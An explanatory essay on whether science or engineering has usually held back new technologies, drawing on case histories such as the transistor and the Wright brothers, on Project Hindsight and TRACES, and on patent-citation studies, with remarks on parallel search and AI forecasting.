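# Science, engineering and parallel search in technological progress, and what they imply for AI

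## What do science, engineering and parallel search mean here?

New technologies come from science, the search for general knowledge of how and why things happen, and engineering, the building of devices and processes that people can use. Since the Second World War, historians, economists and research managers have argued about whether science or engineering usually determines when a technology arrives. They have also argued about whether a sponsor in a hurry should fund parallel search, which means pursuing several technical routes to the same goal at once. Their cases came mostly from weapons, medicines and industry. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same two questions.

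### Science and engineering

Scientific understanding is knowledge of how and why something happens, general enough to predict cases nobody has tried. Engineering is making a device or process perform at the required scale, cost and reliability, with or without a full theory of how it works. An explanation fails if its predictions are wrong, but a bridge can fail because it costs too much, even if every calculation behind it was correct.

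Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the social scientist Herbert Simon held that scientists deal with how things are and engineers with how things ought to be. The philosopher Mario Bunge drew a less sharp distinction. He thought that technology is applied science, but that engineers also need theories about action, which they have to develop through applied research because they cannot derive them from the sciences. The two positions are compatible because Simon was describing engineers' aims and Bunge their methods.

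Engineers therefore have much knowledge of their own, beyond what they borrow from science or pick up as a knack. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, sorted the knowledge used in design into six categories: the basic concept of how the device works and how its parts are normally arranged; criteria and specifications; theoretical tools; quantitative data; practical considerations; and the procedures and ways of thinking that designers use. The theoretical tools and data look much like science, while Vincenti saw the rest as knowledge of what to do.

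Science and engineering overlap in wind-tunnel testing. An engineer mounts a model wing in a stream of air, changes its angle and measures the lift and drag. The readings are facts about how air behaves, but the engineer wants them for one family of wings, and there may be no general theory that supplies them in enough detail. American officials called such work basic research. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research office, used the phrase in 1945 for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics' studies of flight. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, listed fluid mechanics, corrosion and heat transfer in *Support of Basic Research in the Sciences* (1952) among the fields where it wanted to fill gaps in what engineers knew. Generality is the better guide in such borderline cases, because a table of readings for one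 wing helps only with that wing and similar ones, while a rule that links shape to lift also covers wings that nobody has built.

### Where a technology came from and what holds it back

It is easy to confuse two questions about a technology: where the knowledge behind it came from, and what its binding constraint was at a given moment. The binding constraint is the one input whose increase would have brought the technology sooner. Historians can often answer the first question from archives. Answering the second requires judging how much earlier the technology would have come if people had had more theory, more skilled engineers, more money or better materials.

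The origin of a technology can differ from what holds it back, as the white LED lamp shows. A light-emitting diode is a piece of semiconductor that glows when a current passes through it, so the lamp owes its existence to the physics of semiconductors. Red and green diodes had been around for a long time, but a white lamp also needs blue light, which "remained a challenge for three decades" despite considerable efforts in universities and industry, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2014* (2014). Researchers identified a suitable material, gallium nitride, early on, but the Academy reports that practical difficulties in working with it held them back. Isamu Akasaki, Hiroshi Amano and Shuji Nakamura, who succeeded in the early 1990s, built their own equipment and ran thousands of experiments, most of which failed. The lamp therefore originated in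 science, but for most of those thirty years the constraint was largely engineering. It was also partly scientific, since some of those experiments must have taught the three how the material behaves.

The first vaccine, by contrast, came from practice, in 1796, long before anyone knew that microbes cause disease. It protected against smallpox. The lack of theory then delayed the second vaccine. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020), a magazine essay on the history of invention, notes that nobody repeated the success with another disease for almost ninety years, until germ theory had arrived.

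However, a gap in understanding is not always a constraint. Drug makers sold aspirin from 1899, but no one explained how it works until 1971. The missing explanation may have delayed better drugs of the same type, but it did not keep aspirin off the market.

The constraint can also change within a single project. At Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, the inventors of the transistor began with prototypes that failed. They revised the theory of semiconductors, built a first working device, then revised the theory again and arrived at the improved design that became standard. So whether science or engineering limited progress on the transistor depended on the stage of the project.

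### From research to production

Governments have had to define the stages of research to measure what they spend on it. Most use the definitions in the *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a statistical handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. Basic research seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development draws on research and practical experience to make new products or processes, or to improve existing ones.

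The manual's example is a plastic. Chemists do basic research when they study reactions that link small molecules into long chains. They do applied research when they adjust one of these reactions to get a material with a given strength, and development when they scale up the laboratory process and compare ways of manufacturing the material.

Development has several steps. A prototype is an original model with all the technical features of the intended product. Developers of a pump for corrosive liquids, for example, need several prototypes so they can run each to failure with a different chemical. A pilot plant is a trial version of a factory process, which operators run to learn how the process behaves, gather engineering data, design special equipment and write instructions for the people who will run the real plant. The firm then starts trial production, tools up the factory and retrains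 its staff. Technical problems often turn up even after that and require more research, which the OECD calls "feedback" R&D.

These stages differ greatly in cost. Basic research is the cheapest and development the most expensive, according to the National Science Foundation's *Development of National Science Policy* (1952). Figures for research spending leave out some of the engineering that can hold a technology back. Under the OECD's rules, work stops counting as R&D once it is no longer novel. A team that spends months finding the fastest reliable settings for an automatic welding line is therefore not doing R&D, though it is doing engineering and a product may be waiting on it.

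The linear model is the view that innovation runs in order from basic research to applied research to development to production. Scientists discover something general, others see a use for it, developers turn the idea into a product and factories make it. The model's best-known source is *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the report that Bush sent to the US president in July 1945 (reissued by the National Science Foundation, 2023). Bush wrote that basic research yields general knowledge that bears on many practical problems without fully answering any of them, and that applied research provides the complete answers. He held that new products rest on principles first developed "in the purest realms of science", and called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress". He was worried about the balance of spending, because industry and government, whose research was almost entirely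 applied, had gone from spending six times as much on research as the universities and research institutes in 1930 to nearly ten times as much by 1940.

Seven years later the National Science Foundation set out the order explicitly, as a "technological sequence" in which each stage depends on the one before. Bush's role in originating the model is less certain than its reputation suggests. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, found that nobody had documented its precise source. Historians have criticised the model heavily, and the OECD now warns that the order of its three definitions does not imply that one activity leads to the next.

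The model combines two claims, and one can accept the first without the second. The first is that scientific knowledge lies behind most modern products. The second, implied by the pacemaker image, is stronger: more basic research would bring new products sooner. The foundation made this second claim in 1952, when it wrote that unlimited spending on the later stages, without basic research to match, would yield only minor improvements to obsolete processes and equipment. It added that every dollar of basic research saves tens of dollars in development, but gave no calculation. It was a young agency with about $1.1 million in research grants that year, and it had an interest in getting more funding. The blue diode fits the first claim well but the second badly, because the long wait came after researchers had already picked out the material.

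### Parallel and sequential search

Whether science or engineering is holding a technology back, its sponsors often do not know which technical route will succeed. Parallel search means pursuing two or more routes to the same goal at once, when success on any one would be enough. Sequential search means trying the most promising route first and turning to another only if it fails.

Suppose a firm wants a glue that holds in seawater. Its chemists have two recipes. Each takes a year and $1 million to test, and each has a 50% chance of working, regardless of whether the other works. If the firm tests them in sequence, it has a 50% chance of a working glue after one year and 75% after two. The average cost is $1.5 million, because half the time the firm doesn't need the second test. If it tests both at once, it has a 75% chance after one year but always pays $2 million. Testing both at once therefore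 costs $500,000 more on average and avoids the risk of waiting a second year.

Two other ways of employing more people can look like parallel search. If two laboratories test the same recipe, the firm has duplicated its work, which gives some protection against a botched test but none against a bad recipe. If one laboratory makes the resin and another makes its hardener, the firm has divided the labour and needs both to succeed. If each has an independent one-in-two chance of success, the chance of a finished glue is one in four. A programme with thousands of staff may be following only one route, so its size is poor evidence of how widely it is searching.

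The 75% in the example depends on the two recipes failing for unrelated reasons. Correlated routes look different but rest on a shared assumption, so they tend to fail together. Suppose both recipes use the same hardener, which has a two-in-three chance of surviving salt water. If it survives, each recipe has an independent three-in-four chance of working; if it doesn't, neither works. Each recipe alone still has an even chance, but the chance that at least one works falls from 75% to 62.5%. The firm would do better to look for another hardener than to add recipes that use the same one, which could never raise that chance above two in three.

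Real searches often have this structure. Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for a lamp filament, but as Works in Progress points out, he was looking specifically for high resistance, because he knew from the physics of circuits that a high-resistance lamp would need less power. Knowing this saved him many useless trials. But the remaining candidates all depended on the same reasoning about resistance, so if it had been wrong, testing many materials would have helped little.

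The idea of parallel search as a deliberate policy owes much to RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, recommended it most clearly for cases where the sponsor seeks a large technical advance, where it is very uncertain which alternative is best, and where prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. RAND's description of the work adds that early development should be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. A sponsor can then carry several designs while they are cheap, learn which are bad and drop them before the expensive stage begins. Sponsors can also combine parallel and sequential search. Scherer, in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, calculated that such mixtures bring higher profits, and that it pays to back more routes when each is less likely to succeed. In the glue example, a mixed plan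 might test three recipes together and start on three more only if all of them fail.

Bush similarly observed that the results of any one investigation in basic research are unpredictable, but that some fraction of investigations will certainly prove useful. This is a reason to fund many scientists, but it is not parallel search as defined above, because the scientists have no common goal and one person's success does not make the others' work unnecessary.

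Forecasts of AI depend on which of these situations its developers are in. More money may speed up progress a good deal if the remaining work is mostly engineering, with a clear goal and several plausible routes to it. It may not help much if developers lack some piece of scientific understanding, because nobody can say which experiments would provide it.

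## Has science usually come before technology?

According to the linear model, scientists discover a principle first, and the technology that uses it follows. Historians and economists have disputed this historical claim since the 1950s. The dispute is mostly about where technologies came from, but it also bears on what holds them back, because people who can build and improve a device without theory do not have to wait for scientists.

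### The linear model and its critics

In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) called basic research "scientific capital" and gave penicillin and radar as examples of what science had made possible. He also thought basic research needed protection. The political scientist Donald Stokes explains in *Completing the Bush Model* that Bush expected applied work to drive out pure research wherever managers mixed the two.

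Bush conceded that most research during the war had applied existing knowledge. His metaphor of capital is consistent with this, since a country can live off its capital for a while, but it means that wartime engineers depended more on old science than on new discoveries. His claim that a nation relying on others for basic science "will be slow in its industrial progress" (quoted in Tufts Now, 2025) is harder to defend. Britain industrialised first, but the economic historian Joel Mokyr doubts that it led in science. In *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, he points out that British manufacturers took gas lighting, chlorine bleaching and the continuous paper machine from inventors on the Continent.

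Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, held in the 1960s that science and technology mostly develop separately. He concluded from citation patterns that scientists build on recent science and engineers on earlier technology. In his account, engineers do use science, but mainly the settled science they learned as students. Citations are an imperfect guide, because engineers publish little and often have commercial reasons to keep their work secret. Later studies of patents have found more links between science and technology. Price also held that technology helps science through what he called "artificial revelation", in which instruments let scientists see what would otherwise stay invisible. In a column for VoxEU, Mokyr gives the example of Joseph J. Lister's improved microscope of the 1820s, which prepared the way for the germ theory of disease.

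The economist Nathan Rosenberg emphasised this dependence of science on technology. In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), he and the engineer Stephen Kline proposed replacing the linear model with a "chain-linked model". The chain starts with a design rather than research, and continues through testing, redesign and production to marketing. People at each stage send information back to earlier ones. Science lies alongside the chain, and designers use it when they get stuck. An engineer who wants a carburettor that mixes fuel and air more finely first asks whether a known device will do, then asks colleagues, then searches the literature, then consults experts. The firm needs new research only if all of that fails. Designers also give scientists new problems. Thomas Edison, for example, had to pay a mathematician to analyse the parallel circuits in his lighting system.

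Kline and Rosenberg concluded that research starts only a minority of innovations, though these include some of the most important, such as semiconductors and lasers. They added that people often invent things without adequate science. For example, they wrote that nobody had an acceptable analysis of why a bicycle stays upright with a rider on it. They exaggerated, since the mathematician Francis Whipple published equations for a bicycle's stability in 1899, but people had already been cycling for decades by then.

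When engineers lack an adequate theory, they can get design data from systematic tests. Walter Vincenti, who counts such data among his six categories of design knowledge, studied how engineers produce it. In one of his cases, two Stanford engineers, William Durand and Everett Lesley, spent about ten years from 1916 testing model propellers in a wind tunnel. They varied the shape systematically and recorded each model's performance, which gave designers figures that propeller theory could not supply accurately enough. Kline and Rosenberg cite Vincenti's work on performance testing as an example of engineering knowledge that is not science in the usual sense.

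The historian David Edgerton has replied that all these critics were attacking a position few people ever held. The history of economics supports him. *The Old Economics of Science and the Nonlinear Model of Innovation* (Ballandonne, 2018) found that economists of science in the 1950s and 1960s neither developed nor supported the linear model. The main example is Richard Nelson, the RAND economist who recommended parallel development. In *The Economics of Invention* (1959), Nelson wrote that science and invention had influenced each other long before the twentieth century. He noted that the zip and the safety razor needed little science, and that the gas refrigerator arrived long after scientists knew that expanding gas absorbs heat.

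Edgerton's claim is harder to defend outside economics. The National Science Foundation set out its "technological sequence" in 1952, Kline and Rosenberg complained that the linear model was still common in political discussion, and an essay titled *In defence of the linear model* appeared in 2010. Rosenberg was describing specialists when he wrote in 1991 that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022).

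### How much knowledge a technique needs

Mokyr makes the question more precise by separating propositional knowledge, which is knowledge of how nature works, from prescriptive knowledge, which is instructions for making or doing something. Propositional knowledge is broader than science because it includes simple facts that a potter or a farmer has noticed. The part of it that supports a particular technique is that technique's epistemic base, or knowledge base.

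At a minimum, a technique's base contains the fact that the technique works. Inventors can find techniques with only this minimal base by accident or by trial and error. Other techniques need a wider base before anyone can invent them. Mokyr's example is medical imaging by nuclear resonance, which nobody is likely to find by accident.

According to Mokyr, a wider base has two main benefits. It makes an existing technique easier to improve, because people who know why something works know better what to adjust. It also makes researchers less likely to pursue approaches that won't work. If the base stays fixed, further work on the technique brings smaller and smaller gains, and eventually perhaps none. Mokyr thinks this is why the many inventions made before about 1750 did not lead to sustained growth. People then had "engineering without mechanics" and "iron-making without metallurgy", so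 they could invent but soon ran out of improvements.

### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, more than a century before anyone had a theory of how heat does work, but some of the relevant science already existed. In the 1640s and 1650s Evangelista Torricelli and Otto von Guericke had shown that the atmosphere exerts strong pressure, and in 1690 Denis Papin had described a cylinder in which steam raised a piston and the air pushed it back down. Newcomen's engine used the same effect. Steam filled the cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the atmosphere drove the piston into the partial vacuum. Historians have not established how much Newcomen, an ironmonger, knew of the earlier experiments, but an inventor with no idea of atmospheric pressure would have had little reason to try such a machine.

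The engine wasted fuel because each stroke heated and then cooled the same cylinder. In 1765 James Watt had the idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Nelson traced this idea directly to the work of Watt's friend Joseph Black on latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting any hotter. Watt himself denied that Black's theory had suggested it, though he credited Black with showing him how to reason and experiment. Much of the delay that followed was due to manufacturing, because Watt could not get an accurate enough cylinder until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine to bore one.

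Sadi Carnot, James Joule and William Rankine developed thermodynamics later, and largely, Nelson wrote, because they wanted to understand the steam engine and improve it. Carnot showed in 1824 that any heat engine has a maximum efficiency. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that it can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C allow at most 19%, however ingenious the mechanism. At 540°C the maximum is 63%. The formula showed engineers that they needed hotter steam, and therefore better metals. Kline and Rosenberg report that generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took 7 pounds of coal in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, partly because new alloys allowed higher temperatures and pressures.

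By the 1840s, before thermodynamics had much influence on design, engineers in Cornwall were getting several times as much work from a bushel of coal as Watt had. They did it mostly by using higher pressures and comparing one another's published results. This is awkward for Mokyr, because a thin knowledge base evidently left room for a good deal of improvement.

### The Wright brothers' aircraft

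Wilbur and Orville Wright began with other people's data. They calculated the lift of their gliders from a standard equation,

lift = k × wing area × speed² × C,

where C depends on the wing's shape and angle and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. They took C from a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal and used the accepted value of k, which was 0.005 for pounds, square feet and miles per hour. Their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected.

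Late that year they built a small wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 model wings. They found that k was closer to 0.0033, which alone reduces the calculated lift by a third, and that long, narrow wings worked better than the short, broad ones they had been flying. They designed their next glider from these measurements, and it flew well.

The Wrights then had a similar problem with the propeller. Blake Corson, of the Langley Aeronautical Laboratory, dated the scientific study of propellers to Rankine's work in 1865 and William Froude's in 1878. He found no further major advance until about 1915, in part because the early theory gave fairly satisfactory results. The brothers treated the blade as a wing travelling in a circle, much as Froude had, and calculated its thrust from their own wind-tunnel data. They made their first powered flight in December 1903.

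Mathematicians were only beginning to explain lift at that time, and designers had no practical theory of a whole wing until about the end of the First World War. The case therefore fits Vincenti's view best. The Wrights needed correct numbers more than an explanation of lift, and they could get those numbers by measuring.

### The turbojet

Theory came before the turbojet. In his 1980 history of the engine, Edward Constant introduced the term "presumptive anomaly" for cases where the old design still works well, but scientific reasoning implies that it will fail under future conditions or that a very different design would do better. Engineers usually look for a radically new design after the old one has failed.

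By the late 1920s, aerodynamicists could show that a well-streamlined aeroplane might fly far faster than any in service, but that its propeller would work poorly at such speeds. The tip of a propeller blade moves forward with the aircraft and also around the shaft, so its speed through the air is the square root of the sum of the squares of those two speeds. If an aircraft flies at 500 mph (224 metres per second) and its blade tips rotate at 250 metres per second, the tips meet the air at 336 metres per second. The speed of sound at high altitude is about 295 metres per second, so shock waves form on the blades and the propeller loses efficiency.

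Similar reasoning counted against jets while aircraft were slow. A jet engine adds energy to the air, and the share of that energy that pushes the aircraft forward is roughly 2 ÷ (1 + jet speed ÷ flight speed). If the jet leaves at 600 metres per second, this share is 31% when the aircraft flies at 250 mph and 54% at 500 mph. Designers were right to reject the jet for slow aircraft. Frank Whittle, in Britain, planned to fly at 500 mph at 69,000 feet, where a jet would waste less of its energy.

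Whittle applied for a patent in 1930 but did not run an engine until 1937. Hans von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight, in Germany in 1939. Once the two men had the idea, they were limited by money and engineering. They needed efficient compressors, steady combustion in a small chamber and turbine blades that could survive the heat.

### The transistor

Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, reconstructed the history of the transistor from published accounts, laboratory records and conversations with scientists at Bell Labs. By 1900 experimenters knew that semiconductors conduct better when warm and sometimes pass current more easily in one direction than the other, but they didn't know why. Radio makers used semiconductors anyway, in "cat's whisker" detectors. Vacuum tubes took over much of the market in the 1920s. Nelson's main explanation is that engineers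 understood tubes better and so could see how to improve them, which closely fits Mokyr's account.

The physicist Alan Wilson published a quantum-mechanical model of semiconductors in 1931. It contained most of what anyone needed to understand them, but almost all scientists missed some essential points. Current in a semiconductor can flow as electrons or as "holes", which behave like positive charges. Every crystal has both, but physicists concentrated on whichever was more numerous and neglected the other kind, the minority carriers. Meanwhile, metallurgists were learning to make very pure crystals and to add precise amounts of impurities.

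After the war, a group at Bell Labs under William Shockley and Stanley Morgan set out to understand semiconductors. Shockley also hoped to make an amplifier. He calculated that an external electric field could control the current in a semiconductor strongly enough to amplify a signal. When the group tried this in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size and sometimes in the opposite direction. John Bardeen suggested that the electrons affected by the field were trapped at the surface. He and Walter Brattain began testing this idea and looking for a way around the problem. In one experiment, they placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found, to their surprise, that connecting a battery to one increased the current through the other. This device was the first transistor, the point-contact type.

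While trying to explain this result, the group realised that minority carriers mattered. Shockley then worked out a better design, the junction transistor, on paper before anyone built one. "Essentially the theory was the invention," Nelson wrote. But early transistors could change their behaviour when someone slammed a door, and nobody made a reliable junction transistor until 1951, after researchers had found ways to grow and purify better crystals. By 1950 Bell had more people developing the device than doing the research, and it eventually spent more on development too.

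Bush's sequence describes the junction transistor fairly well, but not the point-contact transistor, which came from an experiment with an unexpected result and still had no adequate quantitative theory in 1962. The case also shows a limit to planning a parallel search. Nelson found no sign that anyone had listed the possible routes and chosen among them. Nobody clearly saw the route through junctions and minority carriers before the surface experiments, so managers could not have funded it alongside the others from the start.

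### Period, field and the value of ruling things out

Whether science or technology came first varied among these four cases, and it has also varied between periods. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Koschnick, 2025) tested Mokyr's account on about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles at the time averaged 55 words and served as short abstracts. Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to estimate how innovative each title was and how much it drew on other fields. He then calculated how much more innovative practical works were when they drew more on theoretical ones, and how much more innovative theoretical works were when they drew more on practical ones.

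Both relationships have to be positive if theory and practice were reinforcing each other, as Mokyr believes. Koschnick found a neutral or negative relationship in the early seventeenth century, which turned positive around 1740, after Newcomen's engine and before Watt's. Borrowing from unrelated fields such as poetry and drama showed no such change. These are correlations, and able authors may simply have read more widely. Koschnick did find that fellows of the Royal Society and authors with a university education borrowed more from other fields. But the timing is close to what Mokyr predicted, and it suggests that historians have disagreed about whether science drove the Industrial Revolution because the answer depends partly on the decade.

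Where theory did help inventors, it often did so by showing them what not to try. Carnot's formula ruled out whole classes of improvement to the steam engine, and aerodynamic theory ruled out ordinary propellers at very high speeds. Nelson saw this as a way of reducing the cost of invention. The chemists who developed the contact process for sulphuric acid could predict on paper how most alternatives would turn out, so they had to test only a few. Charles Goodyear had little theory to guide him in improving rubber, so he had to keep trying things. Theory can also end a search altogether. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, but by the nineteenth century, as Mokyr notes, chemists knew enough to see that trying to make gold was a waste of talent.

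A theory does not have to be true to be useful in this way. People drained swamps because they thought bad air caused malaria, and this reduced malaria. But a mistaken or incomplete theory can also lead everyone away from the right answer. Before the war, semiconductor physicists in several laboratories neglected minority carriers, so their approaches were correlated. Adding more laboratories that made the same omission might not have helped much. The physicists discovered it only when an experiment gave a result none of them had expected.

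## How much of technology can be traced to scientific research?

Case histories show that science preceded some technologies and followed others, but they cannot show which order is more common. In the 1960s two US government agencies funded attempts to count the contributions of research to technology. The Defense Department's teams traced improvements in weapons and found almost no recent undirected science behind them. Researchers working for the National Science Foundation traced a handful of mostly civilian innovations and found that most of the events behind them were research done with no application in mind. Economists have since repeated the exercise with millions of patents. These studies all trace where the knowledge in a technology came from, but only some of them help explain what was holding the technology back.

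### Project Hindsight

Between 1945 and 1963 the Defense Department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, and in 1965 its officials set out to learn what they had got for the money. Teams made up mostly of the department's scientists and engineers examined 20 recent systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a radar, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Colonel Raymond Isenson directed the project and wrote its final report, *Project Hindsight* (1969), for the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

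Each team compared its system, where it could, with an older one that did a similar job, and looked for parts that depended on new knowledge. Team members asked the engineers who had designed those parts where they had learned what they needed, then interviewed the people the engineers named, and so worked back to whoever first had the idea. They called each step an "event", meaning a new idea plus the work needed to show it was feasible. They documented 710 events, but the count was far from complete because a team usually had about three months. Isenson estimated that the teams had covered 20% of the events behind the C-141 transport aircraft, but over 95% of those behind two naval mines.

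The teams classed an event as science if it was a theoretical or experimental study of natural phenomena. Technology included inventing a device, developing a new material, working out a manufacturing process, and measuring how a material behaves if a designer needed the figures. The teams classified work by its nature, regardless of where it was done, so a university physicist who built a better radar component was doing technology. They then divided science by its purpose. Directed research started from somebody's problem and ended with a report to whoever had posed it. Undirected research started from an observation and ended with a report to other scientists.

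People who cite Hindsight usually say that 91% of the events were technology, 8.7% applied science and 0.3% undirected science, but the final report gives 91%, 9.0% and 0.2%. The 0.3% comes from a 1967 article in the journal *Science* by Isenson and Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw the project, and the 8.7% is 9% minus 0.3%. The discrepancies hardly matter, since 0.2% and 0.3% of the 710 events both come to one or two. The label "applied science" is more misleading, because Isenson called this category directed basic research, and it could include quite fundamental work as long as it answered a practical problem.

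Isenson's main conclusion was that better weapons came from combining many small advances. It took only five to seven advances to make the howitzer much lighter and increase its range by about 40%, but about 50 advances to upgrade the Minuteman missile. *Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) reported that only 10% of the advances existed when engineers designed the earlier system.

The science behind the weapons was mostly old. According to Isenson, fewer than 16% of the technological events drew on science done since 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from empirical testing or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. This fits Price's view that engineers mainly use settled science. The teams often found engineers relying on textbooks at least 15 years old.

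Recent science had suggested a fundamentally different way of doing something in only two cases: the thermal battery, and the transistor and related solid-state devices. Otherwise, scientists mostly helped by explaining why things engineers already used behaved as they did. For example, noisy torpedo propellers prompted research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles around a fast-moving blade, and designers used the results to make the propellers quieter.

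As a check, two teams studied the same torpedo separately. One documented almost 40% more events than the other, but the sources of funding, types of laboratory and costs were similar. The proportions therefore seem to have depended little on who did the counting, but the rival study soon showed that they depended heavily on the rules for counting.

### TRACES and the reasons for the disagreement

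The National Science Foundation, which mainly funded undirected research, commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. The institute published *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, known as TRACES, in 1968. TRACES covered five innovations: magnetic ferrites (ceramic magnets used in electronics), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a way for chemists to study short-lived molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

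The researchers traced each innovation back about fifty years, and sometimes further. They identified roughly 340 important events and classed about 70% of them as non-mission research, which scientists had done to gain knowledge without regard to its use. About 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% development and application. Non-mission research was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

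Much of the disagreement with Hindsight comes from how far back each study went. Hindsight's teams generally traced technology back only to about 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. Development of the C-141 began in 1961. If undirected research is most common 20 to 30 years before an innovation, the period that mattered most for the C-141 was roughly 1931 to 1941, and Hindsight's rules left out much of it. Isenson knew this, and wrote that undirected science had been "of immense value" over 50 years or more and that none of the scientific events he had counted would have been possible without the great theories of physics.

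The choice of cases pushed the results further apart. Hindsight mostly studied improved versions of existing weapons and counted only what was new in them. If the old radar and the new one both relied on Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the theory was not counted. The contraceptive pill had no earlier version to compare it with, so TRACES could count everything that led to it. TRACES also included two scientific techniques among its five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, and these had scientific origins, as would be expected.

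The two studies also defined undirected research differently. Hindsight's teams classed all eight of their events from the history of the transistor as directed research because the work took place at Bell Labs, which aimed its research at applications. They might have classed some of the events differently if they had looked at each scientist's own motives, but moving all eight into the undirected category would raise its share only from 0.2% to about 1.3%. The boundary between science and technology had more effect, because Hindsight's teams classed as technology much of what the department paid for as research. The department's research budget was about a third the size of its budget for exploratory development, the next stage, yet scientific events were only a tenth as common as technological ones.

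A harder problem is that Hindsight counted all events equally, so the invention of the transistor weighed no more than a better way of welding aluminium. Isenson defended the rule by asking what use a transistor would be in a missile's guidance computer if the capacitors were large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. His argument shows that the computer needed all its parts, but not that they were equally hard to replace. An engineer who lacked one type of capacitor could probably have found another, but no other amplifier matched the transistor's small size and low power use. The result depends heavily on the weights. If each scientific event counted as much as ten technological ones, the scientific share would rise from 9% to about half.

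Isenson accepted part of this objection. He wrote that an event used in many weapons must be worth more than one used in a single weapon, and that undirected science had been comparatively valuable on the few occasions when it was used in a weapon. TRACES has the same weakness, since its 70% is also a share of events and doesn't measure how much each event contributed.

Each sponsor got an answer that suited it, which may not be a coincidence. The Defense Department learned that it had paid, directly or indirectly, for about 95% of the new knowledge in its weapons, and the foundation learned that undirected research lay behind important innovations. Both answers can still be right, because little undirected research contributes to an improved weapon within 20 years, but much of it may contribute to a wholly new kind of product within 50.

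### Four Army systems, forty years later

In 2004 the Army's head of science and technology asked for a smaller version of Hindsight, which became known as Project Hindsight Revisited. Lyons, Chait and Long summarised the results in *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (2006). They had studied the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and two shoulder-fired missiles, the Stinger and the Javelin, again comparing them with their predecessors, and found 134 critical events: 55 for the tank, 44 for the helicopter and 35 for the two missiles. Their definition was broader than Isenson's because it included management decisions, such as choosing a gas turbine for the tank instead of a diesel engine.

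Government laboratories alone produced about 40% of the events, industry alone about 28%, and the two together another 20%. The shares differed a good deal between systems. Government laboratories produced 55% of the tank's events, because the Army had long experience with armour and guns, but only 17% of the missiles' events.

Most of the events came late, in applied research or development. Lyons and colleagues warned against concluding that basic research was unimportant, because they had chosen to count only what improved on the previous tank. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back through solid-state physics to quantum theory and found critical events all the way. They also disagreed with Isenson's view that scientists mainly explain what engineers are already using. They thought basic research supplies the foundations of new weapons, usually well before a project starts,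 and sometimes removes an obstacle during development.

This is plausible, but their count does little to support it, because they left out most of the earlier research. Their main evidence is the history of an anti-tank shell, in which research on propellants, composite materials and the physics of penetration led to a new design. Even in this case, much of the basic research responded to military problems, so Isenson would probably have called it directed.

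### Patents that cite scientific papers

Hindsight's teams needed months of interviews for each weapon. Patents allow much larger samples because they list earlier related work, and computers can match these references to scientific papers. The largest study of this kind is *The dual frontier* (2017), in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million papers. They measured the shortest chain of citations between each patent and any paper. A patent that cites a paper is one step away, a patent that cites that patent is two steps away, and so on.

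"The Dual Frontier" (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) found that 61% of patents link back to at least one paper through a chain of citations, and 80% of papers cited at least once link forward to a later patent. Most of the connected patents and papers were two to four steps from the boundary where patents cite papers directly. Those closest to the boundary also had more influence in their own fields.

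These figures count against the idea that science and technology develop separately, but a long chain of citations is weak evidence that a technology depends on science. If every patent cited ten different earlier ones, three steps back would reach a thousand patents, and it would be surprising if none cited a scientific paper. The 61% is best read as the share of patents with some citation link to science, however remote.

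Lee Fleming and colleagues used shorter chains in *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation* (2019). They counted a US patent as relying on federal research if the government owned it, if it acknowledged federal funding, or if it cited a patent or paper that had such support. Almost a third of recent patents met this test, a much larger share than in earlier decades. Part of the increase may reflect changes in how inventors and their lawyers cite.

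In *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used the National Institutes of Health's own rankings of grant applications to identify the projects that would have lost their funding under a budget 40% smaller. They examined 557 drugs that US regulators had approved since 2000. Just over half had patents citing at least one paper from those projects, but only a few per cent had patents that came directly from them. The share of drugs linked to the projects therefore depends heavily on what counts as a link. Even drugs whose patents cited this research might have been developed without the funding, because other researchers might have made the same discoveries or the drugs' inventors might have managed without them.

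A citation shows that somebody involved with the patent thought an earlier document was relevant, but that person may have been a lawyer or patent examiner who found the paper after the inventor had finished. Citations also understate how much patents draw on old and familiar science, because nobody cites Newton when patenting a gyroscope. They probably understate how much patents draw on the work of other engineers even more. Only 18% of the events in Hindsight were patented. Ideas from scientific research reached their users through published reports 53% of the time, but new designs did so only 21% of the time and otherwise spread through personal contact, which leaves no citation.

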